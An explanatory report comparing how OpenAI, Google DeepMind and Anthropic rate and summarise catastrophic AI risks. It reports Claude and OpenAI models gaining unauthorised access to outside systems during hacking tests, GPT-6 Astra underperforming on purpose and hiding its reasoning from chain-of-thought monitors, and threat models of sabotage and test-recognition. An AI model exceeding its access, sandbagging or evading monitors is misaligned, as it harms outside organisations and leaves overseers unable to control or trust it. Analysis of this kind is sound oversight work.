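The Preparedness Framework that OpenAI (2023) published in December of that year covered cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. Model autonomy included a model's ability to copy itself, acquire resources and do AI research. OpenAI rated each category Low, Medium, High or Critical. For two of the categories, the levels meant roughly this:

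| Level | CBRN threats | Persuasion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low | About as useful as textbooks and search engines | As persuasive as a low-quality article |
| Medium | Helps experts to create a known threat | As persuasive as typical human writing, such as a newspaper op-ed |
| High | Lets someone with basic training create a threat, or an expert develop a new one | As persuasive as someone who can change a whole country's views |
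| Critical | Lets anyone create a known threat, or an expert develop a highly dangerous new one | Can persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests |

The worst-category rule requires levels to be comparable across hazards, but OpenAI's were not. A model that wrote as well as an average columnist was rated Medium, the same as one that helped experts make a known weapon. OpenAI called its levels "speculative" and expected to refine them.

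Each category had a pre-mitigation score for inherent risk and a post-mitigation score for residual risk. For the first, OpenAI planned to test the most dangerous version of the model it could make, including copies it had fine-tuned (trained further) for a particular misuse. For the second, it would repeat the tests with safeguards in place.

OpenAI could release a model only if its post-mitigation score was Medium or below, and could develop it further only if that score was High or below. The pre-mitigation score determined how well OpenAI had to guard the model against theft. If a model scored High for cybersecurity before mitigation and Medium after, OpenAI could sell access to it but had to secure it more tightly, because a thief could run it without the safeguards.

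A bad score in any one of the four categories was enough to block a release. OpenAI acknowledged that the categories were "likely to interact with each other", but it had no category for combinations, such as a model that might persuade an employee to reveal a password and then use it to break into a network.

### One word for three models

OpenAI applied the scorecard to GPT-4o, which it released in 2024. The *GPT-4o System Card* includes the Preparedness evaluations and rates three of the four categories Low.

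In cybersecurity, OpenAI gave GPT-4o 172 hacking puzzles and ten attempts at each. The model solved 19% of those at high-school level, none at university level and 1% at professional level. For biological threats, OpenAI asked it questions about laboratory work, tested how much it helped experts and novices, and concluded that the model was below Medium risk. For autonomy, OpenAI tested it on the steps a model would need to copy itself and keep running. It completed some steps but never finished the whole task in 100 trials.

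Persuasion was the exception. OpenAI compared political articles by GPT-4o with ones by professional writers. The model's articles were no more persuasive overall, but they did better than the human ones in three of 12 cases. Its audio clips shifted opinions 78% as much as human recordings did. OpenAI rated the model's voice Low and its text barely Medium, which made the whole model Medium under the worst-category rule.

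GPT-4o's "medium" rating came from a few persuasive political articles. A reader who saw only the rating learned that the model could be released and that no category was High or Critical, but could easily have thought that it was moderately dangerous in general or that it might help somebody make a weapon.

Two later products, o1 (a model that reasons at length before it answers) and deep research (a tool that searches the web and writes reports), got the same overall rating for different reasons.

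| Category | GPT-4o (August 2024) | o1 (December 2024) | Deep research (February 2025) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cybersecurity | Low | Low | Medium |
| CBRN threats | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Persuasion | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Model autonomy | Low | Low | Medium |
| Overall | Medium | Medium | Medium |

If Low counts as 1 and Medium as 2, the averages are 1.25, 1.5 and 2, so averaging would have shown the ratings rising over six months. Under the worst-category rule, the overall rating stayed at Medium because persuasion was already Medium at the start. Readers could still see the rise in the four category ratings, which is a good reason to print them beside the overall rating, as OpenAI did.

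### The April 2025 revision

In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI replaced the scorecard with Capabilities Reports, which assess whether a model has crossed a threshold, and added Safeguards Reports, which assess how well the protections work. It kept only the High and Critical levels because each triggers specific commitments. The distinction between Low and Medium had not affected whether OpenAI could release a model.

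Safeguards also no longer lower a model's level, because the level now describes what the model can do. Under the old rules, safeguards had to bring a model's score down to Medium before release. OpenAI now judges separately whether a High model's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. An internal Safety Advisory Group reads both reports and makes a recommendation, which the company's leadership can accept or reject.

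OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets five conditions for tracking a capability. The harm must be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do with 2021 tools, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Severe means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Three categories met the conditions: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (a model's ability to speed up AI research). OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological threats, along with most of the old autonomy category, to a list of research topics without levels.

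OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework and said it would address the risk through its rules for how models behave, limits on political campaigning, and investigations of misuse. Persuasion was the only category in which GPT-4o had scored above Low, so under the new framework OpenAI would have had no threshold to report for that model.

Critics objected to several of the changes. Courtney Radsch, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told Fortune that persuasion could be very dangerous for children and for people in authoritarian states. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of OpenAI, attacked a clause that lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. He thought it showed that none of the commitments was firm. OpenAI had said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment,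 and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, but the company itself would decide whether it had met these conditions.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, noticed that the company no longer required tests of fine-tuned models and had left this off its list of changes. This is the most serious objection for anyone who relies on the threshold statements, because tests of the ordinary version can miss that a little extra training would take a model over a threshold. OpenAI has since tested some specially trained versions anyway. In 2026 it ran its hardest biology tests on a "helpful-only" model, which doesn't refuse dangerous requests.

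The case for the revision is also fairly strong. Until 2025, OpenAI considered its models safe mainly because they weren't capable enough to do severe harm. That reason would soon no longer apply, and a scorecard that had two levels for harmless models and little about safeguards was a poor fit for more capable ones.

### From High to Critical in two months

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) covers three models: Sol, the most capable, and the cheaper Terra and Luna. OpenAI treated all three as High in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, and found that none reached High in AI self-improvement. It said the models were below Critical in cybersecurity because, in tests, Sol and Terra could find software flaws and pieces of attacks but could not carry out a whole attack on a well-defended target by themselves.

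On 3 September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model at the Critical level. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a model reaches that level in cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a goal.

OpenAI's experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and a goal, and supervised it without offering ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had taken control of a version that turned out to lack some of the usual protections, and it needed another 12 hours to take control of the official release. It also gained higher privileges on a hardened operating system in less than 12 hours. Irregular, an outside security company, got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 realistic challenges, compared with 34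 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it solved none of the seven hardest, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI could have used these results to argue for a High rating, but it chose the stricter one.

Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI must halt development of a model rated Critical until it has specified adequate safeguards. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks to strengthen its protections, and limited access to the most advanced hacking abilities. OpenAI had also paused some training for two weeks earlier, after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, during a hacking test. It restarted a large training run on 28 August, announced the Critical rating on 1 September and released Astra two days later.

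Under the 2023 rules, OpenAI would have had to show that safeguards lowered Astra's score by two levels, from Critical to Medium, on the same tests. In 2026 it only had to judge that the safeguards were sufficient. Outsiders have no score to check that judgment against, though the newer standard may be just as strict. OpenAI publishes a summary of its Safeguards Report and keeps the rest internal, partly because the details could help attackers.

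OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed on 17 November. The new version of Astra was again rated Critical in cybersecurity and High in biological and chemical risk, and it was the first model OpenAI had released that was rated High in AI self-improvement. The smaller GPT-6.2 Sol had the same ratings, except that it stayed below High in self-improvement. In a detailed review, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) praised OpenAI for admitting that Astra had reached High in self-improvement, but doubted that the added monitoring and alignment checks would be enough "if it mattered most".

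### Treating a model as High

OpenAI often writes that it is "treating" a model as High, which is weaker than finding that the model is High. In August 2025, it "decided to treat" the reasoning version of GPT-5 as High in the biological and chemical domain. According to a passage preserved by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to company web pages, OpenAI did not have "definitive evidence" that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. It applied the safeguards as a precaution.

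The reasoning is precautionary. Proving that a model can help a novice make a weapon would require long laboratory studies with real novices, and a company that waited for them might release a dangerous model in the meantime. If the company instead adds safeguards that turn out not to be needed, some biologists get unnecessary refusals.

A year later, OpenAI still rated Astra High in biology as a precaution. It used four tests of practical laboratory knowledge, each with a threshold based on how well experts do:

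| Test | Threshold | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published lab protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Hands-on knowledge and troubleshooting | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished lab protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra passed two of the four thresholds on its unadjusted scores. It passed a third because OpenAI counts a refusal as a correct answer, since a model may know the answer it refuses to give. This is sensible for a safety test, but it means training a model to refuse more can raise its measured danger. OpenAI also thinks two of the tests may now be too easy to be useful, and that laboratory studies might eventually change its conclusion.

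The summary omits most of this doubt. In the detailed biology section, OpenAI describes its decision to treat Astra as High as precautionary, but at the start of the same chapter it writes that Astra "reaches" High. A reader who stops there will think OpenAI has established that Astra reaches High, when it has only declined to rule that out.

### Distance from the line

In September 2026 OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra below High in self-improvement, and 11 weeks later it rated Astra's successor High. The September rating didn't show that the threshold was close, though the detailed results gave some warning. Astra had found the cause of 78% of a set of real bugs in OpenAI's research experiments, bugs that had taken researchers hours or days to fix. OpenAI said this was a clear improvement on GPT-5.6 Sol but below its threshold for High.

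On one biology test for Critical, predicting how well variants of a virus shell would assemble, Astra scored 0.528 against a threshold of 0.6. It would have passed a threshold of 0.5. On another, predicting how well bat coronaviruses would enter cells, it scored at best 0.45 against a threshold of 0.75. OpenAI set most of the biology thresholds using internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it calls them preliminary.

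A single level also covers a wide range of models. OpenAI first applied High cybersecurity protections to a general-purpose model in March 2026, according to its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026). Four months later it gave GPT-5.6 Sol the same rating. The biology rating has been High since GPT-5, although SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, found that GPT-6 Astra got the highest scores it had seen on its virology tests.

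The strength of the safeguards varies even more. OpenAI attacked several models with prompts meant to trick them into giving severely dangerous biological help. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 10.3% of the time, GPT-6 Luna 73.0%, GPT-6 Sol 81.3% and GPT-6 Astra 98.2%. OpenAI rated all four High in biology and released them all. The test put GPT-5.6 Sol at a disadvantage, because OpenAI built the prompts to defeat older models and switched off the separate filters that protect real users. SecureBio tested the models with safeguards in place and found a smaller gap. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66.2%. A reader could not learn from the High rating that Astra was better protected than GPT-5.6 Sol, or that Astra still answered about one in six of those requests.

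Some of Astra's safeguards depend on software that reads its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. OpenAI found that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what this reasoning revealed. When told to, Astra could deliberately underperform on a test without the monitors detecting it. The UK government's AI Security Institute estimated that, without writing out any reasoning, Astra could solve maths problems that take a person about 31 minutes, up from under four minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute did not test whether Astra evades monitors in practice, and OpenAI's tests suggest that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to break safety rules.

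These findings matter for the threshold statements themselves, because a model that can hide its abilities could test below a threshold it has actually crossed. OpenAI lists deliberate underperformance among its research topics, so deliberate underperformance has no High or Critical level. The finding still appears in OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a one-page list of the seven most important facts about the launch. Five of the seven describe improvements or new protections. The other two are the jump in hacking ability and the decline in how well OpenAI can monitor the model. The Rasmussen study's executive summary gave readers much less help in finding the study's bad news.

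### Google DeepMind's earlier warning

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, first published in May 2024, defines critical capability levels at which a model without extra safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. The September 2025 version has levels for CBRN threats, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research, and takes a more exploratory approach to models that might undermine human control.

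Google DeepMind's tests have an alert threshold below each critical level. Suppose that solving 80% of a set of hacking tasks would indicate the critical level, and that models usually gain no more than 15 points between rounds of testing. An alert at 65% would give the company time to prepare safeguards before a model reached the critical level. If a new model gained 25 points at once, it could go from below the alert threshold to above the critical level before the safeguards were ready.

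The alert gives readers some information about how close a model is to a critical level, which OpenAI's statements leave out. In its November 2025 report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind stated that the model had reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks but no critical level. The model solved 11 of 12 hard challenges in an older set of hacking tests, which triggered the alert. It solved none of the 13 in a newer, harder set, which supported the view that it was still below the critical level.

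An alert gives no further information once a model has passed it. Gemini 2.5 Pro had also reached the cyber alert earlier in 2025, so the two models got the same statement even though the newer one was more capable. Google DeepMind responded to the earlier alert by testing more often and speeding up work on safeguards.

A warning also has to arrive in time for people to use it. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published the first model card for it, a short safety document, about three weeks later. In August, 60 British politicians signed a letter accusing the company of breaking an international pledge on transparency. Google said it was keeping its commitments.

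The table sets Gemini 3 Pro beside GPT-5, which came out three months earlier, and OpenAI's newest model:

| Hazard | GPT-5 reasoning model (August 2025) | Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biological and chemical | Treated as High | Critical level not reached | High |
| Cybersecurity | Below High | Alert reached, critical level not reached | Critical |
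| AI research | Below High | Critical level not reached | High |
| Persuasion or manipulation | Not tracked | Critical level not reached | Not tracked |
| Overall rating | None | None | None |

In this table, OpenAI uses "critical" for the higher of its two levels, while Google DeepMind uses it for any level that calls for extra safeguards. A Gemini model at a critical level might therefore only be High on OpenAI's scale.

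OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked different questions about biology, so the biology row doesn't show that GPT-5 was more dangerous than Gemini 3 Pro. A model reaches OpenAI's High level if it gives a novice meaningful help compared with the tools of 2021. It reaches Google DeepMind's threshold if it helps people with low to medium resources enough to add to expected harm on a severe scale. OpenAI also rated GPT-5 High without proof that the model had reached that level. Two equally capable models could therefore get opposite results, and a government that wanted to compare them would have to run the same tests on both.

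The companies also disagree about which hazards to track. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025, five months after OpenAI removed persuasion from its own. If a future OpenAI model became dangerously good at changing people's political beliefs, its ratings in the three tracked categories could stay the same.

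## Anthropic's Risk Reports

OpenAI and Google DeepMind mainly report what their models can do. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, also rates the risk itself, in words such as "low" and "very low". Each rating covers the whole company and takes its safeguards into account, so it describes residual risk. Anthropic has published these ratings in two long Risk Reports, in February and August 2026. In the second, it raised several ratings and disclosed that a safeguard the first report relied on had not been running for about 50,000 contractors.

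### What the policy requires

Anthropic publishes Risk Reports under a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks that dates from 2023. Under earlier versions, the company committed to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable, whatever its competitors did. It dropped that commitment in version 3, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic justifies the change in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4, by arguing that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The company now separates what it plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it doesn't promise to follow the recommendations if others don't.

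No rating in a Risk Report blocks a release by itself. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer read the report and decide what to do. Anthropic has promised delays in a few situations, for instance if it is clearly ahead of every competitor with a highly capable model and can't yet make a strong argument that the risk is contained. Under OpenAI's 2023 scorecard, by contrast, a High rating after mitigation ruled out a release.

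A Risk Report covers every model that Anthropic has released, plus any model used only by its staff that could pose significantly more risk than earlier ones. A system card would miss these internal models because it comes out when a model is released. The August report includes "Model 2", an unreleased model more capable than Claude Mythos 5, the strongest model Anthropic had announced by then. Staff use Model 2 heavily, and Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company has no plan to release it.

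Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report describes the situation on a coverage date, which can be up to 30 days before publication. Anthropic introduced the coverage date in July so that its staff would not have to add very recent changes at short notice. The report published on 14 August has a coverage date of 15 July, the longest gap allowed. Mowshowitz remarks in *Anthropic Risk Report* that such a gap would have seemed fine a year earlier and now seems long. If Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it must publish a separate analysis of that model's risks.

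In the February report, Anthropic set out to assess each risk in two ways. It would measure marginal risk against a baseline of other developers' systems, and it would estimate the risk across the industry if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's. The industry-wide estimate matters because five companies with equally dangerous models could each truthfully report a small marginal risk.

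The policy adds requirements when Anthropic finds the industry-wide risk high but goes ahead partly because its own contribution is small. Anthropic must then compare itself with its competitors, set out the benefits of continuing, and describe what it has done to warn the public. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees Anthropic alongside the board, must also approve the report.

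Anthropic can redact the public version to comply with the law, protect trade secrets or privacy, or keep dangerous details from attackers. It must acknowledge each redaction, and at least 200 employees see the full text. External review is required only if a model has crossed the policy's threshold for automating AI research and the redactions stop outsiders from assessing the conclusions. Anthropic decides whether both conditions hold, but the Trust can request a review at any time. Anthropic calls external review an experiment because no established organisations or procedures exist for it.

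### Four ratings in February

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February opens with a summary table that runs over three pages. In brief:

| Hazard | What could happen | Why Anthropic thought the risk was limited | Rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High-stakes sabotage | A model misuses its access inside an organisation and makes a later catastrophe more likely | No sign of dangerous, coherent goals; monitoring and audits | Very low but not negligible |
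| Automated research and development (R&D) | AI speeds up research so much that it upsets the balance of power or gets out of control | Models far from fully automating the work | Very low |
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Individuals or small groups get access to such weapons | Filters, vetting of exempt users, protection against theft | Very low but not negligible |
| New chemical and biological weapons | Better-resourced groups create weapons far more destructive than Covid-19 | Models not yet capable enough | Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty |

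Anthropic (2026) says on its policy's web page that Risk Reports "quantify risk", but it has not published probabilities for these ratings. The UK risk register defines a likelihood of 4 as 5% to 25%, whereas Anthropic's table doesn't specify whether "very low" means one in a thousand or one in a million, or over what period. "Very low but not negligible" is presumably worse than "very low", but Anthropic published no scale that would confirm this.

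There is a reasonable case for using words instead of numbers, because there is no record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate a rate, and Anthropic describes the threat from new weapons as inherently uncertain. But Anthropic could have published a wide range for each word, such as one in 10,000 to one in 1,000 a year. This would have conveyed the uncertainty and let readers check whether "low" meant the same thing for sabotage as for weapons.

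The hazards also overlap. Anthropic gives priority to kinds of sabotage that could make other catastrophes much more likely, for example by 50%. If the chance of such a catastrophe is otherwise 2%, such sabotage would raise it to 3%. Anyone adding up the risks from the four hazards would need to know whether the ratings for the other three already include that extra percentage point.

### From four ratings to a cost-benefit test

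Directly below the table, Anthropic uses the ratings to justify its business. It writes that the risks are low for each hazard and that, given this, its continued development and deployment "pass a societal cost-benefit test". The benefit it cites is staying in a position to do useful things. It lists three later in the report: especially beneficial uses of AI, making safer practices practical, and informing the world about AI.

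A cost-benefit test normally compares a total cost with a total benefit, and the summary contains neither. Suppose the catastrophe would kill 100 million people. At a chance of one in 100,000 a year, the expected toll is 1,000 deaths a year, and at one in 1,000 it is 100,000. Many people would call both chances low, but they might want very different benefits before accepting them. Four low risks can also add up to a total that isn't low, depending on how they are related.

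The benefit is just as hard to estimate. Anthropic's presence at the frontier could justify a good deal of risk if its safety research makes every developer's models safer, but it does harm if Anthropic's progress mainly makes competitors hurry. Anthropic discusses both acceleration and benefits in a later chapter, but readers of the summary have to trust the result of the comparison.

### How Anthropic breaks down misalignment risk

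In August, Anthropic renamed the first hazard "misalignment in high-stakes settings" and gave a more formal argument for its rating. A misaligned model pursues goals its developers did not intend. The February report had described eight ways such a model could cause a catastrophe, including deliberately poor work on safety research, hidden flaws in code, and corrupted training data for its successors.

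August's *Risk Report* (2026) divides the hazard into three kinds. Known misalignment is what Anthropic has already observed. Unknown context-dependent misalignment would appear only in some circumstances, and unknown pervasive misalignment would affect a model's behaviour nearly everywhere. The risk from each kind is the product of three factors:

Risk = probability that the misalignment exists × expected harm if it does × fraction of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

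*Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a LessWrong post by an outsider, describes this structure. The total is the sum of the three products, so Anthropic is in effect summing expected losses, but it describes the factors in words instead of numbers. Anthropic claims that the expected harm from the first two kinds of misalignment is low and that safeguards are likely to prevent a catastrophe from either. It considers severe pervasive misalignment very unlikely, but thinks safeguards are only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if it exists.

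Invented numbers show how the structure behaves. Here harm is on a scale where 100 is the worst possible catastrophe:

| Kind of misalignment | Probability | Expected harm | Fraction not prevented | Risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Known | 1 | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.002 |
| Unknown, context-dependent | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.003 |
| Unknown, pervasive | 0.01 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Total | | | | 0.055 |

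Pervasive misalignment makes up 91% of this total, although its probability is only 1%. If the probability were 3%, the total would nearly triple. With numbers like these, the rating would depend mostly on the probability of pervasive misalignment, which is the hardest factor to observe.

Anthropic supports its judgment that severe pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" with four lines of evidence, each of which supports only a weaker claim by itself. Experience with earlier models and Anthropic's alignment tests each suggest that such misalignment is "unlikely". Experiments with deliberately adversarial training and a review of how Anthropic trained the models in question each suggest only that it is "somewhat unlikely".

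Several weak arguments can make a strong one if they are independent. Suppose the odds start even, two arguments rated "unlikely" each cut them by a factor of four, and two rated "somewhat unlikely" each halve them. The odds fall to 1 to 64, a probability of about 1.5%. But if all four arguments share a flaw, together they may be no stronger than the best of them, which would leave the probability at 20%. One possible shared flaw is that models behave well because they recognise tests. Anthropic lists this among the limitations of its assessment and acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

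### Why the misalignment rating rose

On 30 July, two weeks before the second report came out, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems. The models were taking hacking tests built by an outside partner. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the test instructions told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the real internet.

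Another case followed on 4 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a report from the UK's AI Security Institute that Claude Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions online during the institute's hacking tests. This time the testers had deliberately connected the model to the internet, so a misconfiguration could not explain its access.

Anthropic raised its misalignment rating from "very low" to "low", although it thought its existing arguments could plausibly still support "very low". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 attributes the change to greater uncertainty after the incidents came to light.

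Greater uncertainty can raise the estimated risk even if the most likely figure stays the same. Suppose assessors were sure that the chance of a catastrophe was 0.1%. After a surprise, they still think that figure is probably right, but they see a 10% chance that they have misunderstood the models and that the true figure is 5%. The probability-weighted average is now 0.59%, nearly six times the original.

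The change was cautious, but it means the rating depended on Anthropic's judgement about how far to trust its formal argument, so another team could accept all eight of the argument's claims and publish "very low".

Anthropic later found a fourth incident. For its July disclosure it had searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests, but the search missed some tests that also had internet access. Staff noticed these in August, while assembling transcripts for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. A broader search of 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious. The fourth incident happened in January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, the model the February report focuses on. When Anthropic rated that model's sabotage risk "very low but not negligible", the incident had already happened, but nobody had recognised it.

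### Eleven months without filters

The February rating for known chemical and biological weapons depended partly on classifiers, programs that read conversations with a model and block dangerous ones. Anthropic first released models with these classifiers in May 2025. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the classifiers did not run on contractors' conversations from then until April 2026, a gap that covered about 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges.

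The gap had existed for nine months when Anthropic published its first Risk Report, but the company didn't know about it. In August, Anthropic disclosed the gap and retroactively changed the February rating, which had been "very low but not negligible". In the September system card, Anthropic describes the risk in this category as "low, but still not negligible".

The danger created by the gap is hard to judge. To cause harm, a contractor would have had to want a weapon, discover that the filters were off, and get help that made a real difference. If one person in a million would try, the expected number of people trying among 50,000 contractors is 0.05. On that assumption "low" seems defensible, but people who take contract work with an AI company may differ from the general population, and a hostile group could have applied for the work deliberately.

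Anthropic deserves credit for the retroactive change. Its policy requires each Risk Report to cover noteworthy cases like this one, in which safeguards departed from the previous description. But readers in February could not have seen the problem, because Anthropic's table listed the filters as a safeguard without showing what share of conversations they covered. As at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant, the rating was good partly because nobody had noticed a fault.

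### How the news covered the ratings

Most news coverage led with misalignment or Model 2, but The Next Web argued that the missing filters were the report's most serious disclosure. Misalignment made an easier headline because Anthropic had changed one short rating to another, while the details of the filter gap were in the fourth chapter of a 186-page document.

Some of the coverage also misdescribed the hazards. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) says "Threat Model 1" covers catastrophic harms such as biological weapons, while "Threat Model 2" covers "smaller hazards" such as a model tampering with an organisation's systems. It reports that the second risk had risen. Anthropic actually numbers its two autonomy hazards separately from its two weapons hazards, and misalignment is the first autonomy hazard. Anthropic did not consider it small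 either, and in February judged the potential impact of sabotage to be nearly as large as that of its other top risks.

SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) then summarised the SiliconANGLE article and repeated the mistake. Both articles also date Anthropic's disclosure of the hacking incidents to June instead of July. A reader who saw only SC Media's version was three summaries away from the evidence, and would have thought that a minor hazard had grown slightly.

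An overall rating would have hidden the changes between February and August. In February the highest of the four ratings was "low", for new weapons, and Anthropic described all the risks as low. In August it could still call them low, although it had raised the ratings for misalignment and known weapons. As with OpenAI's three "Medium" models, readers had to compare the separate ratings to see any change.

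### Automated research and METR's reviews

Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for automated R&D in addition to the rating. The company's models cross the threshold if they could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress and further acceleration seems likely. Doubling the pace means making two years' progress in one. In the policy's example, computing power and efficiency each grow threefold in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling the pace would produce an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in one year.

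On 8 July, a week before the coverage date of the August report, Anthropic revised this definition to settle an unclear case. Suppose progress would have slowed to half its old pace without AI tools, but the tools keep it at the old pace. AI has then doubled the pace from what it would have been, but the threshold is not crossed because progress is no faster than before. Anthropic reasons that the threshold should detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and that a steady trend may simply continue. This is sensible, but readers could wrongly take "not crossed" to mean that AI contributes little to the research.

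Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that by the summer Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that went into Anthropic's production systems. Anthropic believed that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. On a test of how well models could substitute for the company's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, according to Mowshowitz. Anthropic concluded that it had not reached the threshold, but with less confidence than before.

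The rating for automated R&D rose from "very low" in the February Risk Report to "low" in the August one, but readers disagreed about whether it had changed. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post for security professionals, counts only two increases, for misalignment and known weapons, and lists automated R&D as staying at "low". The September system card adds to the confusion because Anthropic writes there that it will "continue to assess" the risk as low, which is true from August onwards but not from February.

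METR has reviewed this part of both reports, with access to some non-public material for the February one. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR writes that it does not think the February report "adequately supports its conclusion" that the risk was very low. This is a criticism of the published case, and the risk may still have been very low. One weakness is visible in Anthropic's policy. The hazard includes research in energy, robotics and weapons, but Anthropic's tests focus on AI research, which it considers easier to assess and better suited to the strengths of current models.

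METR saw a private version of the August report and extensive internal data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models in use on 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The two findings are compatible, because models should cross an early warning threshold before they become dangerous. A reader told only that METR agreed the risk was low would miss its more urgent finding.

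METR published that review on 5 November, twelve weeks after the report and nearly four months after the coverage date. By then, Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 and concluded that it did not cross the threshold either. Under the policy, Anthropic asks reviewers in a full external review to comment within 30 days of receiving a report. Even 30 days is slow when a more capable model can arrive within weeks, though a faster review would probably have been less thorough.

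The terms of a review also affect its value. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the misalignment rating on METR's behalf. They describe their work as relatively lightweight because they could use only the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication. It made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions, but readers can't know whether a harsher review would have appeared. METR had better terms for the November review. Anthropic could remove only non-public information, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had removed any and whether any finding depended on it.

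The August report also contains Claude's review of the misalignment assessment. The review may catch errors in the reasoning, but it can't replace an outside review, because a misaligned model would have a motive to approve the assessment.

### Hazards outside the four ratings

None of the four ratings covers people who use Claude to break into computers. This is the most notable gap in the summary, because Anthropic's models have advanced most visibly in hacking. SiliconANGLE describes Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, as the first model that could automatically find large numbers of severe software flaws. Anthropic published its system card for Mythos 5.1 on the day OpenAI announced its Critical cybersecurity rating for GPT-6 Astra, but Risk Reports have no equivalent rating for comparing the two companies' models.

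Cybersecurity affected the August summary only indirectly. Claude's behaviour during hacking tests made Anthropic less sure of its misalignment rating, but the summary did not rate the risk of a criminal using the same abilities to attack a hospital.

Anthropic says its Risk Reports are for the catastrophic risks it considers most important, meaning harms on the scale of existential threats or the fundamental destabilisation of global systems. It wants to keep its policy focused on those risks, and it deals with other dangers through its usage rules, research and separate legal compliance documents. A narrow scope helps because a long list of lesser hazards would distract from the worst ones. But a large enough cyberattack on power or water could plausibly destabilise a country.

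Anthropic assesses hacking in its system cards. In the June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it judged that breaking its cybersecurity safeguards was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". In the September card, it described Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as having the strongest hacking abilities of any model it had released. It therefore gave Fable 5.1 a wider safety margin, even though the model's filters would block some harmless work.

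The four ratings also omit manipulation. In September, a version of Mythos 5.1 without the usual safeguards took a test of how well it could run an influence campaign. It scored within the range that Anthropic associates with its second tier of harmful manipulation. Anthropic reported the result in a system card of more than 200 pages and called it inconclusive, because the test appeared too easy and used simulated people as targets. Google DeepMind has a critical level for this hazard and would have had to report whether a model had reached it.

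## Summaries required by AI law

Large AI developers must now summarise their most serious risks, but they still largely choose how. European Union (EU) law requires them to assess and reduce those risks, and most have agreed to send a regulator a detailed report on each model. California has required public summaries since January 2026, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect in January 2027. None of these laws sets a common rating scale or requires an overall grade. EU officials can read far more than the public can, but American state officials, like the public, mostly get summaries.

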